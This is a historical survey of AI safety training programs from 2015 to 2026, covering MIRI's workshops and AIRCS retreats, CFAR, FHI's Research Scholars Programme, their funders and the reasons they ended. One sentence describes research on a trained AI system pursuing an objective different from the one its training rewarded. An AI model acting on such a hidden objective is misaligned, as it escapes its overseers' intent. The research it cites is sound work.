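# AI safety entry programs that ended or changed identity, 2015 to 2026, and why

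## What entry programs are and how they come to an end

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. An entry program is a workshop, bootcamp, fellowship, project camp or advising service that helps people start work in the field. Such programs are a form of field-building, which is work that increases the number or ability of people in a research field. Organisers have launched dozens of these programs since 2015, and many have closed, paused, or continued under another name or at another institution.

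### Why the field built its own way in

Most research fields recruit through universities. A student takes courses, finds a supervisor and spends several years on a doctorate, learning what counts as a good question. In 2015 AI safety offered very little of this, and few professors could supervise a thesis on the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked outside any university, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley launched only in 2016, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

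Researchers also disagreed about what the work consisted of. A research camp that volunteers designed for newcomers in 2018 offered projects in agent foundations (mathematical research on how idealised agents reason and decide), machine learning safety, policy and strategy, and human values. Someone well trained for one of these areas might have almost no training for another.

The volunteers' case for the camp is the clearest early statement of why the field needed special programs. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, McGrath and colleagues (2018) argued that few experts had time to train anyone, and that no clear path led from being "interested/concerned" to being an "active researcher". They proposed a camp that would need little of the experts' time. An adviser would spend one or two sessions of several hours helping to shape the projects, and a similar amount of time commenting on drafts at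 the end. In between, some 20 participants in teams of three to five would work online for five to ten hours a week over several months, then spend two weeks together finishing their papers. The organisers admitted that short projects would favour small extensions of existing work. They presented the camp as a low-commitment way for participants to find out whether research suited them, not as a full replacement for a PhD. They set modest targets of first drafts from three of the five teams, and funding or a research job within a year for at least three participants.

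By 2026, programs like these had become the default way into the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from that spring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Experienced mentors are still scarce. Given the low acceptance rates, a recent program is unlikely to have closed for lack of applicants, though the review also notes that several fellowships did not fill all their places.

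### The main formats

The formats differ mostly in length and in what participants do. A short workshop is a few days of talks, exercises and discussion; MAIA, the AI safety student group at MIT, has held some in which students build a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, from scratch. A bootcamp is full-time technical training lasting about a week to a month. ML4Good, for example, runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, according to its 2026 announcement *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* In a supervised project camp, small teams do research, usually part-time and unpaid, with occasional guidance from someone more experienced; AI Safety Camp, the program that grew out of the 2018 proposal, describes its method as "learning-by-doing". A paid fellowship gives participants a stipend and a mentor for around three months of full-time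 research. Staff at an advising service talk to people one at a time about what to learn and where to apply, without a curriculum. In the formats that run in rounds, the people who take one round together are a cohort.

These formats form a rough sequence. The 2026 guide *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises beginners to take an introductory course, then a bootcamp, then one or more part-time projects before applying for a full-time fellowship. Later stages are harder to get into. About 20% of applicants got into one large part-time program, SPAR, in autumn 2025, about 5% into the summer 2026 round of the MATS fellowship, and at most 1.6% into a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. The guide also notes that many fellowship mentors assume familiarity with the material from one bootcamp, ARENA. When an earlier program closes, the later ones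 may therefore be worse off even if they haven't changed.

### Who pays and who hosts

Participants seldom pay, and all the programs in that guide are free. A free program that loses a grant has no fees to raise, so it can keep operating only for its runway, the time its remaining money will last.

The money has come mainly from a few philanthropic funders. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest, is funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The fund uses donations to make small grants to individuals and new projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, active since 2019,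 distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The FTX Future Fund began funding the field in 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed when the exchange collapsed that November.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million for Coefficient Giving, $35 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3 million for the LTFF, though many of its figures are its compiler's best guesses from public information. The LTFF has mattered more to entry programs than its size suggests, because its grants of $5,000 to $200,000 suit a new project with two organisers and no track record. Coefficient Giving mostly finds its grantees through its own research. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, about half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient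 Giving, so an organiser who applied to both was partly asking for the same money twice.

A host provides rooms, payroll, a legal body that can sign contracts, and often a name that attracts applicants, none of which a grant can supply. Some programs have operated within a university or a research organisation. Others have used fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal body of its own. Student groups and nonprofits also host programs together, as MAIA and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative did with a bootcamp. Some programs have had no institutional host. For the first research camp, in 2018, two funders paid for rented holiday homes on Gran Canaria.

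### Ended, paused, transformed

A program has ended if its organisers closed it with no plan to resume. It is paused if they stopped it but left open the possibility of restarting it. It is transformed if it continues under a new host, name or purpose, for example through a spin-out, in which it leaves its parent organisation to become independent.

These are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Life, Death, and Zombies*, Searing (2020) studied eight small mental-health nonprofits in New York State, four of which seemed from the official filings to be dead. Interviews with their leaders confirmed only one death. Another of the four was operating normally. A third, which Searing calls a zombie, had never disbanded but no longer did anything towards its mission. The last had dissolved, and most of the same people had then set up a new organisation with a similar aim, which Searing classes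 as reincarnation.

An entry program that has been paused for years, with no staff and no restart date, has ended, even if nobody has announced it. If the organisers of a closed bootcamp start a fellowship, the bootcamp has still ended, however similar the two are, unless the organisers or the host carried over its curriculum, its funds or its claim to be the same program. A different program that later serves the same people is a successor.

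### Four causes and a test

When a program stops, people nearly always give one or more of four reasons. The program loses its funding. Its staff are exhausted, and nobody replaces them. The organisers or their funder change strategy because they think the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Or the program comes into conflict with its host institution, which withdraws permission, posts or premises.

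Money is the easiest of these reasons to state in public, but research on other small charities suggests some caution about it. *How Nonprofits Close* (Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz, 2005) draws on insiders' accounts of 31 nonprofits around Minneapolis and St Paul that closed between 1980 and 1994. Most were very small, with little or no paid staff. Former directors and board members described a financial crisis in 15 cases and a loss of commitment inside the organisation in 24, with people leaving, caring less or quarrelling. The researchers' full model of how a closure unfolds fitted ten of the organisations, and it still fitted all ten after they removed the financial crisis from it. They concluded that a financial crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a nonprofit to close.

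That result is weaker than it looks, because the model still included decreased funding after "financial crisis" was removed. The 31 accounts also came only from organisations that had closed, although the researchers had surveyed surviving charities for years, so the analysis could not show how many organisations had the same troubles and survived. The interviews do support a common order of events, which 15 of the 31 cases followed: a shock (a failed program, a lost grant, a mission accomplished), then a loss of commitment among insiders, then closure. Searing, with only eight cases, came to a similar view, that financial difficulties tend to be symptoms of deeper conditions and that trouble managing people matters at least as much.

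It helps to separate the immediate cause, which made the next cohort impossible or unwanted, from the underlying cause that produced it. One arts organisation in the Minneapolis study closed partly because it had too few staff to go on, a shortage caused by the divorce of its co-directors, who had been married to each other. With entry programs, the immediate cause is often a refused grant. The funder may have refused because it had no money, thought the program weak, had new priorities, or had nobody free to read the application. The last reason is plausible, since *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* described Open Philanthropy's AI safety teams in 2023 as short of capacity rather than funds, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* counts only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers in the world.

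These causes can mostly be sorted by asking whether the program would have continued if one missing thing had been restored and everything else had stayed the same. For a bootcamp that closed when its grant ran out, the question is whether the staff would have run another cohort if a donor had replaced the grant in full. If so, lack of money was the immediate cause. If they were already leaving, or had decided that the training no longer suited the field, the end of the grant only determined when the program closed. The same test applies to exhaustion by imagining a competent new organiser, to strategy by imagining a leadership or funder that still held its earlier view, and to a host by imagining that the institution dropped its objection. The question can then be asked again about whatever caused the grant to end or the organiser to leave.

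The test can mislead in two ways. If a program lost both its grant and its only organiser, restoring just one would not have kept it open, so the answer is "no" for each, even though together they explain the closure. The two losses should then be treated as a joint cause. The answer can also be "yes" too easily, because a large enough sum could pay for a new organiser, new premises and a new legal home, and lack of money would then explain every closure. The test should therefore imagine restoring only the grant the program used to have.

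Researchers can't test the cause of a closure directly, so they have to infer it from other evidence. Useful evidence includes whether the organisers turned down money that was on offer or kept looking for it, whether the same people started something similar once funds appeared, and whether comparable programs with the same funder or host survived.

### What evidence there is

Nearly all the evidence about how these programs end comes from the people involved. Organisers write closure notices and sometimes longer retrospectives. Funders explain their grants, and occasionally their refusals, in short public notes or in replies on the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the field's public debate. Official records help little. The United States has no definitive register of nonprofit closures, as Searing points out, and a program that was never its own legal entity leaves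 no filing when it stops.

There is almost no independent measure of results to check this testimony against. MATS reports that 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found little comparable data for other fellowships and gave several reasons to expect lower figures, especially for short or remote ones. Duckles and colleagues describe this as a general problem for charities, whose outcomes may take years to appear, so insiders end up negotiating among themselves what counts as success. Funders who call a program weak and organisers who call it excellent therefore usually can't prove their claims.

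Organisers and funders also have something at stake. Organisers often write while they are raising money. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* leads with a "seven-year track record" and quotes a former participant who guesses that, without the camp, a full-time job in the field would have come at least a year later. That may well be true, but such a document would not quote a disappointed participant. After a closure, the same organisers need work in a small field where a few funders pay for most of the jobs, so they have a reason to blame a general shortage of money rather than one funder's judgement. Funders have their own reasons to cite high standards or a tight budget, and may keep quiet about a program's faults out of kindness. Even principled reasons for closing need checking. An opinion piece in Innovators Magazine complains that the language of voluntary sacrifice lets some founders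 avoid questions about why they really went out of business.

Honest witnesses are sometimes wrong too. Duckles and colleagues did not think anyone had lied to them, but many of their witnesses were the people who had taken the blame, and some closures had happened more than ten years earlier. They had only one witness for 21 of the 31 organisations, and where they had two, the accounts sometimes conflicted. Statements made before a closure therefore deserve more weight than later ones. So do admissions that reflect badly on the speaker, such as an organiser admitting that few participants went on to research, or a funder admitting that an application sat unread.

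Programs that ended without an announcement are the hardest to document. *Map of AI Safety v2* describes a public map of the field with a "graveyard" for discontinued projects, one of the few standing lists of its kind. Other records may contain little detail. The EA Forum wiki entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists three grants and a closing date of July 2023 for a group that supported newcomers, but gives no reason for the closure. A bootcamp that ran once and never announced a second cohort may leave only its old call for applications. The surviving accounts therefore come disproportionately from organisers who like to write, and they probably favour the causes that are easiest to admit.

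## 2015 to 2021: MIRI's workshops, summer fellowships and AI Risk for Computer Scientists

MIRI was teaching newcomers before most other entry programs existed. Between 2015 and early 2020 it ran mathematics workshops, a yearly summer program and finally a series of free retreats for programmers. It ran the summer program and the retreats with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a California nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at residential workshops. The closest thing to a closing notice for any of these programs is a short update that MIRI later added to the retreats' web page. The evidence for why MIRI stopped them therefore has to come from its yearly reviews, which it wrote partly to persuade donors, and from comments its staff posted online.

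### Mathematics workshops

In the summer of 2015 MIRI held six three-day introductory workshops in Berkeley, each with nine to eleven people, including staff. At each one, participants from universities and technology companies discussed the open problems in one topic and started projects on them, according to MIRI's online list of these events, *Research Workshops*. Three workshops covered decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Two covered logical uncertainty, the problem of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. One covered Vingean reflection, the problem of how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

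All of this was about agent foundations, and it suited people who could already do mathematics. Scott Garrabrant came to the first workshop from UCLA, and Abram Demski came to a later one from the University of Southern California. Both later joined MIRI's staff, and in 2018 they wrote "Embedded Agency", MIRI's main public work on agent foundations that year.

The workshops covered a wider range of topics in 2016. Four that spring and summer, on subjects such as transparency and how to specify what people want from a machine, each drew 14 to 20 people. From August 2016 to April 2017, MIRI also held four small workshops for researchers with machine learning backgrounds, on long-term safety problems that they could model in existing systems. A weekend event in March 2017 was for people with technical training who had not worked much with MIRI. The last event on the list, in July 2018, brought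 together summer interns from MIRI and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

MIRI also supported MIRIx, a set of volunteer-run groups that met in their own cities to study the same kind of problem. In 2019 it published the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, a handbook for individual researchers and new groups. A MIRIx group needed only a few willing people and a place to meet, so it could easily lapse without an announcement.

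### The summer fellows

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which MIRI and CFAR ran every year from 2015, was longer than MIRI's workshops and easier for an outsider to enter. In 2018, when it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program, it lasted two and a half weeks. That September, MIRI (2018) reported that more than 170 people had applied for 30 places, compared with 50 applicants for 20 places the year before, so the acceptance rate fell from about 40% to under 18%. MIRI judged the 2018 program more mathematical than the previous one and better at starting collaborations that continued afterwards. At the end, participants wrote up new analyses in many blog posts.

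For the fifth program, in August 2019, MIRI (2019) invited mathematicians and programmers with "a serious interest in making technical progress" on AI alignment. Finalists had one or two interviews, and those accepted got free food and lodging at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay. The teaching covered noticing one's own biases, spotting gaps in arguments and the main disagreements in the field. Participants then spent several days attempting research alongside MIRI staff. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2019) reports that 31 people attended over 14 days and that the researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch visited. MIRI said that winter that it was considering a shorter version for 2020, but no sixth program seems to have followed.

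### Workshops to find engineers

While the summer program continued, MIRI changed what it wanted from recruits. In 2017 it began researching ways to build AI without gradient descent, the trial-and-correction method that trains today's neural networks. The work required software as well as proofs, and MIRI kept most of it secret by default. At the end of that year it announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff within two years. MIRI (2019) explained in its review of 2018 that the new research benefited more from a large team than the old research had, and needed skills that were "a lot easier to hire for".

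AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) began in February 2018 as part of this hiring push. MIRI and CFAR ran it together in the same former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay. The workshops were free and lasted four to four and a half days. On MIRI's web page for the program, *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers offered to pay for flights from anywhere in the world. They recruited mainly from communities whose way of thinking they considered suited to the problem, such as functional programmers, who build programs from mathematical functions. Much of MIRI's own code was in Haskell, a functional language.

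Classes ran all day in small groups, with long breaks for conversation and walks. Some of the material was CFAR's, including "double crux", an exercise in which two people who disagree look for a belief that, if false, would change both their minds. The rest covered forecasts of when powerful AI systems might arrive, different researchers' views on where the technical difficulties lay, and possible lines of research. MIRI researchers introduced their own work and that of other groups. Unlike participants in a research camp, attendees didn't have to produce a paper or finish a project.

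Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, chose the participants, taught classes on AI risk and conducted most of MIRI's technical interviews for engineers. He also managed a much smaller program, the AI Safety Retraining Program. Open Philanthropy gave $150,000 in 2018 to fund three to six months of study for a few highly skilled people who might then move into alignment work full-time. MIRI took no formal applications. Two people received grants that year, at a cost of $54,000, and one of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. Shlegeris still described the program as active in November 2019, but MIRI did not mention it in its review of 2020.

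CFAR's involvement in AIRCS grew over time. A former staff member recalled in 2021 that the series had started as a more or less independent project that borrowed some logistical help, and had become one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. At the end of 2019, CFAR (2019) estimated that it had been spending about a third of its staff time on AIRCS, and described the workshops as "designed to recruit and train programmers for roles doing technical alignment research".

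### What the workshops produced

MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. It reported that one attendee had joined its staff full-time, four had interned there, around ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several had gone to other safety organisations. MIRI did not say how many people had attended. CFAR staff said in early 2020 that recent workshops had about 15 participants each, while one participant remembered about 20.

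At 15 to 20 people each, eight workshops had 120 to 160 participants. MIRI gained one full-time employee for every 120 to 160 people it flew in, a yield of under 1%. Counting the four interns raises the yield to between 3% and 4%. If all ten good prospects had also joined, and none of them were among the interns, it would have reached 9% to 13%. The 2018 cohorts may have been larger than the later ones, which would lower the yield. CFAR staff gave 23 as the size of an earlier workshop that they had improved on.

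The next year went better, though it is hard to tell how much AIRCS contributed. In a December 2019 appeal to donors, MIRI (2019) counted eight new research staff since the end of 2017 and a ninth due in February, just short of its goal of ten. It said its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS, which had run another eight times. Even if all nine had come that way, the yield over two years would have been 3% or 4%. The true figure was probably lower, because Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, had already been a research intern at MIRI. Shlegeris said in November 2019 that MIRI had hired about five engineers in a year when he had expected ten, partly because he now thought it should be pickier about technical ability.

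Counting only MIRI's own hires can understate or overstate the effect of AIRCS. It leaves out anyone who took a safety job elsewhere. In August 2019 CFAR counted eight alumni who had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since the workshops began, and said that roughly half of them gave AIRCS a substantial part of the credit. That implies the workshops changed about four careers in a year and a half, though the evidence is the alumni's own reports, and they had reason to feel grateful. Some participants must also have used the ideas without changing jobs, or sensibly decided that the work was not for them, and no count includes either result. But MIRI also sent some people to AIRCS who had already applied for a job, and it might have hired the best of them without a workshop.

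A count of hires also misses the research the programs produced. Hubinger wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* with Garrabrant and three collaborators from outside MIRI. The paper analyses how a trained system can end up pursuing an objective different from the one its training rewarded. Garrabrant, who also helped write "Embedded Agency", considered the two about equally important for explaining the main difficulties of alignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had four outside or visiting authors, but only one of them appears among the hires.

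### A course and a job interview

The most detailed account by a participant comes from Arthur Milchior, a French logician who attended AIRCS as a candidate for an internship he did not get. He warned readers that the rejection had probably influenced his review. MIRI still linked to it, and to the staff's replies, in its *February 2020 Newsletter*.

Milchior had applied after Shlegeris publicly urged software engineers in the effective altruism movement to consider MIRI. He passed an online quiz, had two hour-long calls, and did a two-day programming task, for which MIRI paid him well. MIRI then wanted to meet him at a workshop before deciding. At Bodega Bay the teachers asked everyone to practise the techniques on a personal problem. His main problem was that he needed a job, and the person helping him with it might have a say in whether MIRI hired him. In exercises called circles, participants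 told a group what they were feeling at that moment, and Milchior wondered how honest he could safely be. The organisers also asked him to fill in a feedback form before they had given him an answer, and MIRI rejected him half a week later.

Milchior also complained about the teaching. Much of the four days went to subjects other than AI, and another participant asked aloud why. Milchior left without knowing what someone like him could do about AI risk, or what an engineer at MIRI did all day. He also wrote that he was glad he had gone, and that staff took care over how people coped with a frightening subject.

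Shlegeris disputed some of the remarks that Milchior attributed to staff but conceded that the workshop had decided the matter. He had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in right away, and had invited him as a gamble. He called the overlap between course and interview awkward, said he thought he had warned applicants about it, and wrote, "I wish I knew how to do it better." Anna Salamon, who led the workshops for CFAR, replied that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting program for MIRI, and that CFAR hoped its alumni would go into many kinds of AI safety work. She thought small changes to the format were slowly making it less awkward.

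One rejected applicant can't represent the several hundred people who attended, and a colleague who had been to many such events thought the tension troubled Milchior more than most. But Salamon later went further than he had. In a fundraising post for CFAR in late 2025, she wrote that at the old workshops she had mostly judged which guests deserved attention by whether they might do good AI safety work, donate, or spread the group's ideas, and that she regretted this. Her account is strong evidence that recruitment affected the workshops as a whole, not only the few participants who had applied for jobs.

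### How AIRCS stopped

In an appeal at the end of 2019, MIRI called AIRCS "the best way we know of" to bring talented people into the field. It planned ten workshops for 2020 and expected to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021. But in the same appeal Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that the new research had gone more slowly than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, though he still thought it was on a productive track.

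The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas because of COVID-19, and many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in small quarantine groups. The workshops could not continue because they involved flying in participants from around the world to share bedrooms.

In December 2020 MIRI gave up the research that AIRCS had been staffing. Soares wrote in that month's update (MIRI, 2020) that the project "has, at this point, largely failed". He said that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, did not have enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Some staff were leaving because the new direction would not suit their skills, others were trying to rescue parts of the research, and the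 leadership was looking for a different plan. The update did not mention AIRCS or the summer program.

By autumn 2021 vaccines had made residential events possible again in California, but AIRCS did not return. In an online discussion that October about the ties between CFAR and MIRI, Salamon explained that MIRI had paid the direct costs of AIRCS and lent researchers to teach it in order to recruit for particular research programs, which it had since discontinued. She called this "the main part of why no AIRCS post vaccines, not just COVID".

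Salamon was well placed to know, and she wrote within a year or so of the events, but she also had reasons to favor this explanation. People in the discussion were complaining that CFAR had become a hiring channel for MIRI, so it helped her to say that this was over. In the same comment she invited other groups to pay for similar workshops, which would have been harder if she had blamed the workshops. Earlier documents support her account, though, because CFAR and MIRI both described AIRCS as a means of recruitment while it was still running.

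MIRI wrote on the AIRCS page that, as of 2023, it was not actively planning any workshops but might run more events in future. AIRCS was therefore officially paused, but in practice it had ended, because it had no date for another workshop, no organiser and no research for recruits to join.

### Testing the other explanations

The pandemic determined when the workshops stopped, and it would have prevented most of the ten planned for 2020 whatever MIRI thought of its research. But the workshops did not return once people could meet again, in 2021 or in the two years that followed. COVID-19 may also have contributed indirectly. MIRI reported that its researchers worked faster and changed course more readily in their rural groups, and that the biggest such change was abandoning the 2017 research. Had everyone stayed in the Berkeley office, MIRI might have taken longer to give up on that research,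 and AIRCS might have run for another year.

Lack of money explains much less about why the programs ended. MIRI's appeal in the winter of 2019 did fall short, raising about $601,000 of its $1 million goal. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from others. Its income was roughly $6.4 million, and it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million, partly on relocating staff. But it had begun the year with reserves that would last more than a year. In December 2020 it also chose not to hold its usual winter fundraiser, which an organisation closing programs for lack of money would not normally do. It already had strong support and wanted to wait until it had firmer plans to show donors.

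A grant that could pay for the workshops was still running when they stopped. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI's general support, and listed the summer fellows program, the workshops for computer scientists and the internships among the activities it expected MIRI to carry out.

CFAR had its own supporters, and received $150,000 in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant round, three times what MIRI got. But CFAR has since said that a large majority of its donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because it recruited for MIRI or because they believed it would help in some other way. In October 2021, Salamon commented that new workshops would depend on somebody else paying the direct costs or lending researchers. If another sponsor had replaced exactly what MIRI had contributed, CFAR might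 well have run something like AIRCS again. On CFAR's side, then, AIRCS ended because MIRI stopped sponsoring it, which followed from MIRI's change of strategy.

Exhaustion among the instructors probably made it harder to restart AIRCS and may be why nobody pressed for its return, though it does not explain why MIRI stopped sponsoring the workshops. Shlegeris said in late 2019 that Salamon led every AIRCS workshop and would not have had time for twice as many, so the series depended heavily on her. CFAR now describes working weeks of more than 60 hours in those years and says many of its instructors had "very hard times". Salamon went through what she calls an existential crisis in 2020 and came to doubt the value of recruiting for MIRI. Her offer of October 2021 suggests she would still have run such workshops for a willing partner, but by then Shlegeris had moved on to help start Redwood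 Research, an AI safety laboratory.

There is also no sign of a dispute between the two hosts. MIRI planned more workshops in response to a yield of one hire from eight workshops, which weakens the more plausible explanation that low yield ended the program, though that yield would have justified a cut.

The collapse of the 2017 research is a weaker explanation for the end of the summer program, and does not by itself account for it. The program was older than that research. It also served mathematicians, while the research needed engineers, and MIRI went on supporting mathematics on a smaller scale after 2020. The pandemic explains why the program did not run in 2020. After that, MIRI's leaders had no research plan and so had little to offer new fellows, and CFAR, which had shared the work, was running almost nothing for outsiders. Neither organisation seems to have given a public reason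 for ending the program.

### MIRI and CFAR afterwards

In late 2020 MIRI was still considering becoming a home for many kinds of alignment research, which would have given it a reason to recruit again. It spent the next two years looking for a promising plan and did not find one. In 2023 it changed its purpose, and it announced the change at the start of 2024. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. They now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans, and expected policy work and public communication to take priority over research. They had been surprised by how seriously officials and the public took the danger after the release of ChatGPT. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI could still contribute most through research.

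The change made a revival of AIRCS less likely. MIRI still intended to expand its research team, partly to explain its results better, but research was no longer its first priority. Engineers who asked about working on AI safety were often advised to apply to Redwood.

CFAR was active from 2012 to 2020 and then went quiet until the middle of 2025 (CFAR 2025). When it announced new workshops that year, it asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality instead of "the" Center, because it no longer wanted to look like the one official home of its subject. It held workshops in California in November 2025 and near Austin in January 2026, and scheduled another for the San Francisco Bay Area from 30 September to 4 October (CFAR 2026). They last four and a half days, like the old ones, and about two thirds of the classes are familiar. The instructors now work part-time. Participants pay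 $2,000 to $5,000 depending on income, whereas AIRCS was free.

CFAR's workshops have resumed, but they are no longer a way into AI safety. Salamon says CFAR does not design them to recruit people for the field, and she no longer promises that attending will help with AI risk. The workshops have therefore been transformed, while AIRCS has not continued. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years and directed its curriculum, advised people to stay away from CFAR's workshops, saying that some staff had not reliably put participants' interests ahead of their own aims. He thought this had caused no problem for more than 95% of participants, and declined to give details.

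When CFAR gave up its old purpose, it also lost the argument that had brought in most of its donations. Salamon wrote in late 2025 that CFAR had no proven way to pay for itself, and that if the new approach could not support it, she would close it rather than return to the old approach.

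## 2018 to 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute's scholars programme and its conflict with Oxford

In October 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford started its Research Scholars Programme, which put nine people on two-year salaries and left them largely free to choose what to work on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including the danger from advanced AI. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, so it had to follow Oxford's rules on hiring and accepting money. The programme stopped recruiting after three rounds, months after its main funder had paid for more scholars.

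### The Research Scholars Programme

Sandberg (2024), who had worked at FHI since 2006, writes in its closing report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, that the institute's job advertisements drew many applicants, but staff often found them too attached to narrow topics and not interested enough in linking their research with anyone else's. FHI started the programme so that promising young researchers could spend two years learning its broader approach by working alongside its staff. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, led the programme.

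The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) paid its scholars according to experience and did not require a research record. Its *Research Scholars Programme* page describes the posts as "somewhere between a research degree, a residency, and a research fellowship". Applicants submitted a list of questions they were curious about and short plans for two projects, but did not have to carry out either plan if admitted. FHI told people who already had a clear long-term topic that they might do better to start a PhD.

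In Oxford, scholars could join four six-week project cycles a year, each under a supervisor. In the second year they chose a larger project lasting three to six months. An adviser met each scholar every two weeks, and a board chosen by the scholar reviewed progress every quarter. Most of the scholars' time remained free. Their common subject was what FHI called macrostrategy, the study of which present actions matter most for the long-term future. They could pursue it by writing papers, advising a government or setting up an organisation.

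In August 2020 Rose Hadshar (2020), the programme's project manager, published comments from about 11 of the first 19 scholars. She was recruiting for the third round and had left out some questions, but several comments were frank. Scholars valued the freedom, but many found it hard. One, trained in mathematics, had underestimated how hard it would be to judge progress without a supervisor to set the goal or a proof to check. Others missed having senior people in their own subject. One thought the programme had helped with personal growth much more than with career or "altruistic impact".

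The organisers also told readers who asked about the programme that nine of about 150 applicants had started in the first cohort and ten of about 250 in the second, and that FHI planned to take eight in the third. The share of applicants who started therefore fell from 6% to 4%, though a few others had turned down offers. Asked what percentage were chosen from cold applications, one organiser replied from memory that just under half of those selected were people the selection committee had not previously known.

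### Doctoral scholarships and a summer fellowship

FHI also funded doctoral students. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* notice offered up to eight scholarships to people starting a doctorate in 2019–20, in subjects from computer science to international relations. Each came with full funding, a desk at FHI and the chance to take part in the scholars programme. According to Sandberg, the students came from nearly every division of the university and studied subjects including law, clinical medicine and zoology.

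The Centre for Effective Altruism had run the summer fellowship in 2018 and 2019 and wanted to stop. Hadshar and a colleague took it over in early 2020, and the pandemic forced them to hold it online. About 300 people applied, over three times as many as the year before. FHI took 27 fellows for six weeks, up from 11 in 2019. Eighteen volunteer mentors from FHI, other research institutes, Open Philanthropy and OpenAI supervised 24 of the fellows.

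The organisers had expected little from a remote programme, but they found more strong applicants and willing mentors than they had expected and concluded that it could work. On a scale where 2 meant "very valuable" and 1 "valuable", fellows gave mentoring an average of 1.73 and introductions to FHI staff 1.67. A series of talks that had taken a lot of organising scored 1.08. Fifteen of the 27 reported some difficulty with their mental health during the six weeks. Four of them said the fellowship had contributed, two because its goals were so open-ended. Scholars on the two-year programme had also complained that their posts were too open-ended.

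The organisers judged the fellowship clearly worthwhile but not clearly an outstanding success, and thought it had produced proportionally fewer obvious successes than the smaller 2019 fellowship. They said they had made little effort to collect negative feedback, for example through anonymous complaints, and that this had probably made their evaluation too favourable. They wrote advice for the next year's organisers, but no second FHI fellowship seems to have followed.

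### Where the scholars went

These programs covered more than AI safety. Thirteen of the summer fellows worked on AI governance and three on technical AI safety, while the other 11 worked on biosecurity, macrostrategy or policy. About half of the 15 items on FHI's list of research by its scholars concern AI. The rest include papers on engineered pathogens, a study in *Science* of measures against COVID-19, and a proposal for making decisions under moral uncertainty.

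*Risks from Learned Optimization* is on the list too, because one of its authors, Chris van Merwijk, was a research scholar. MIRI could fairly count the same paper, so adding up the outputs of different programs overstates their combined output.

Ten scholars left in autumn 2020. The first cohort had started with nine, so at least one of the ten must have joined separately or left early. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three stayed at FHI: van Merwijk joined its AI safety team, Cassidy Nelson continued to co-lead its biotechnology team, and Max Daniel became a manager of the scholars programme. Carina Prunkl moved to Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI, and Ashwin Acharya to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. Ozzie Gooen received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing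 Fund to run a new research organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to start an Oxford doctorate on autonomous machines, and Xavier Tierney was starting a master's degree in economics.

Of the eight, only van Merwijk was going straight into a technical AI safety job, though three others were moving to posts or studies closely connected with AI. This was a good result for a program that wasn't specifically meant to train AI safety researchers. But FHI had accepted about one in 17 applicants for the first cohort, and many of the people it chose would probably have found good positions without the program.

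### A grant that depended on hiring

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2018 recommended up to £13.3 million for FHI over three years. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The donors committed £6 million at the start and earmarked the rest for recruiting staff. The gift also covered the scholars programme until 2021.

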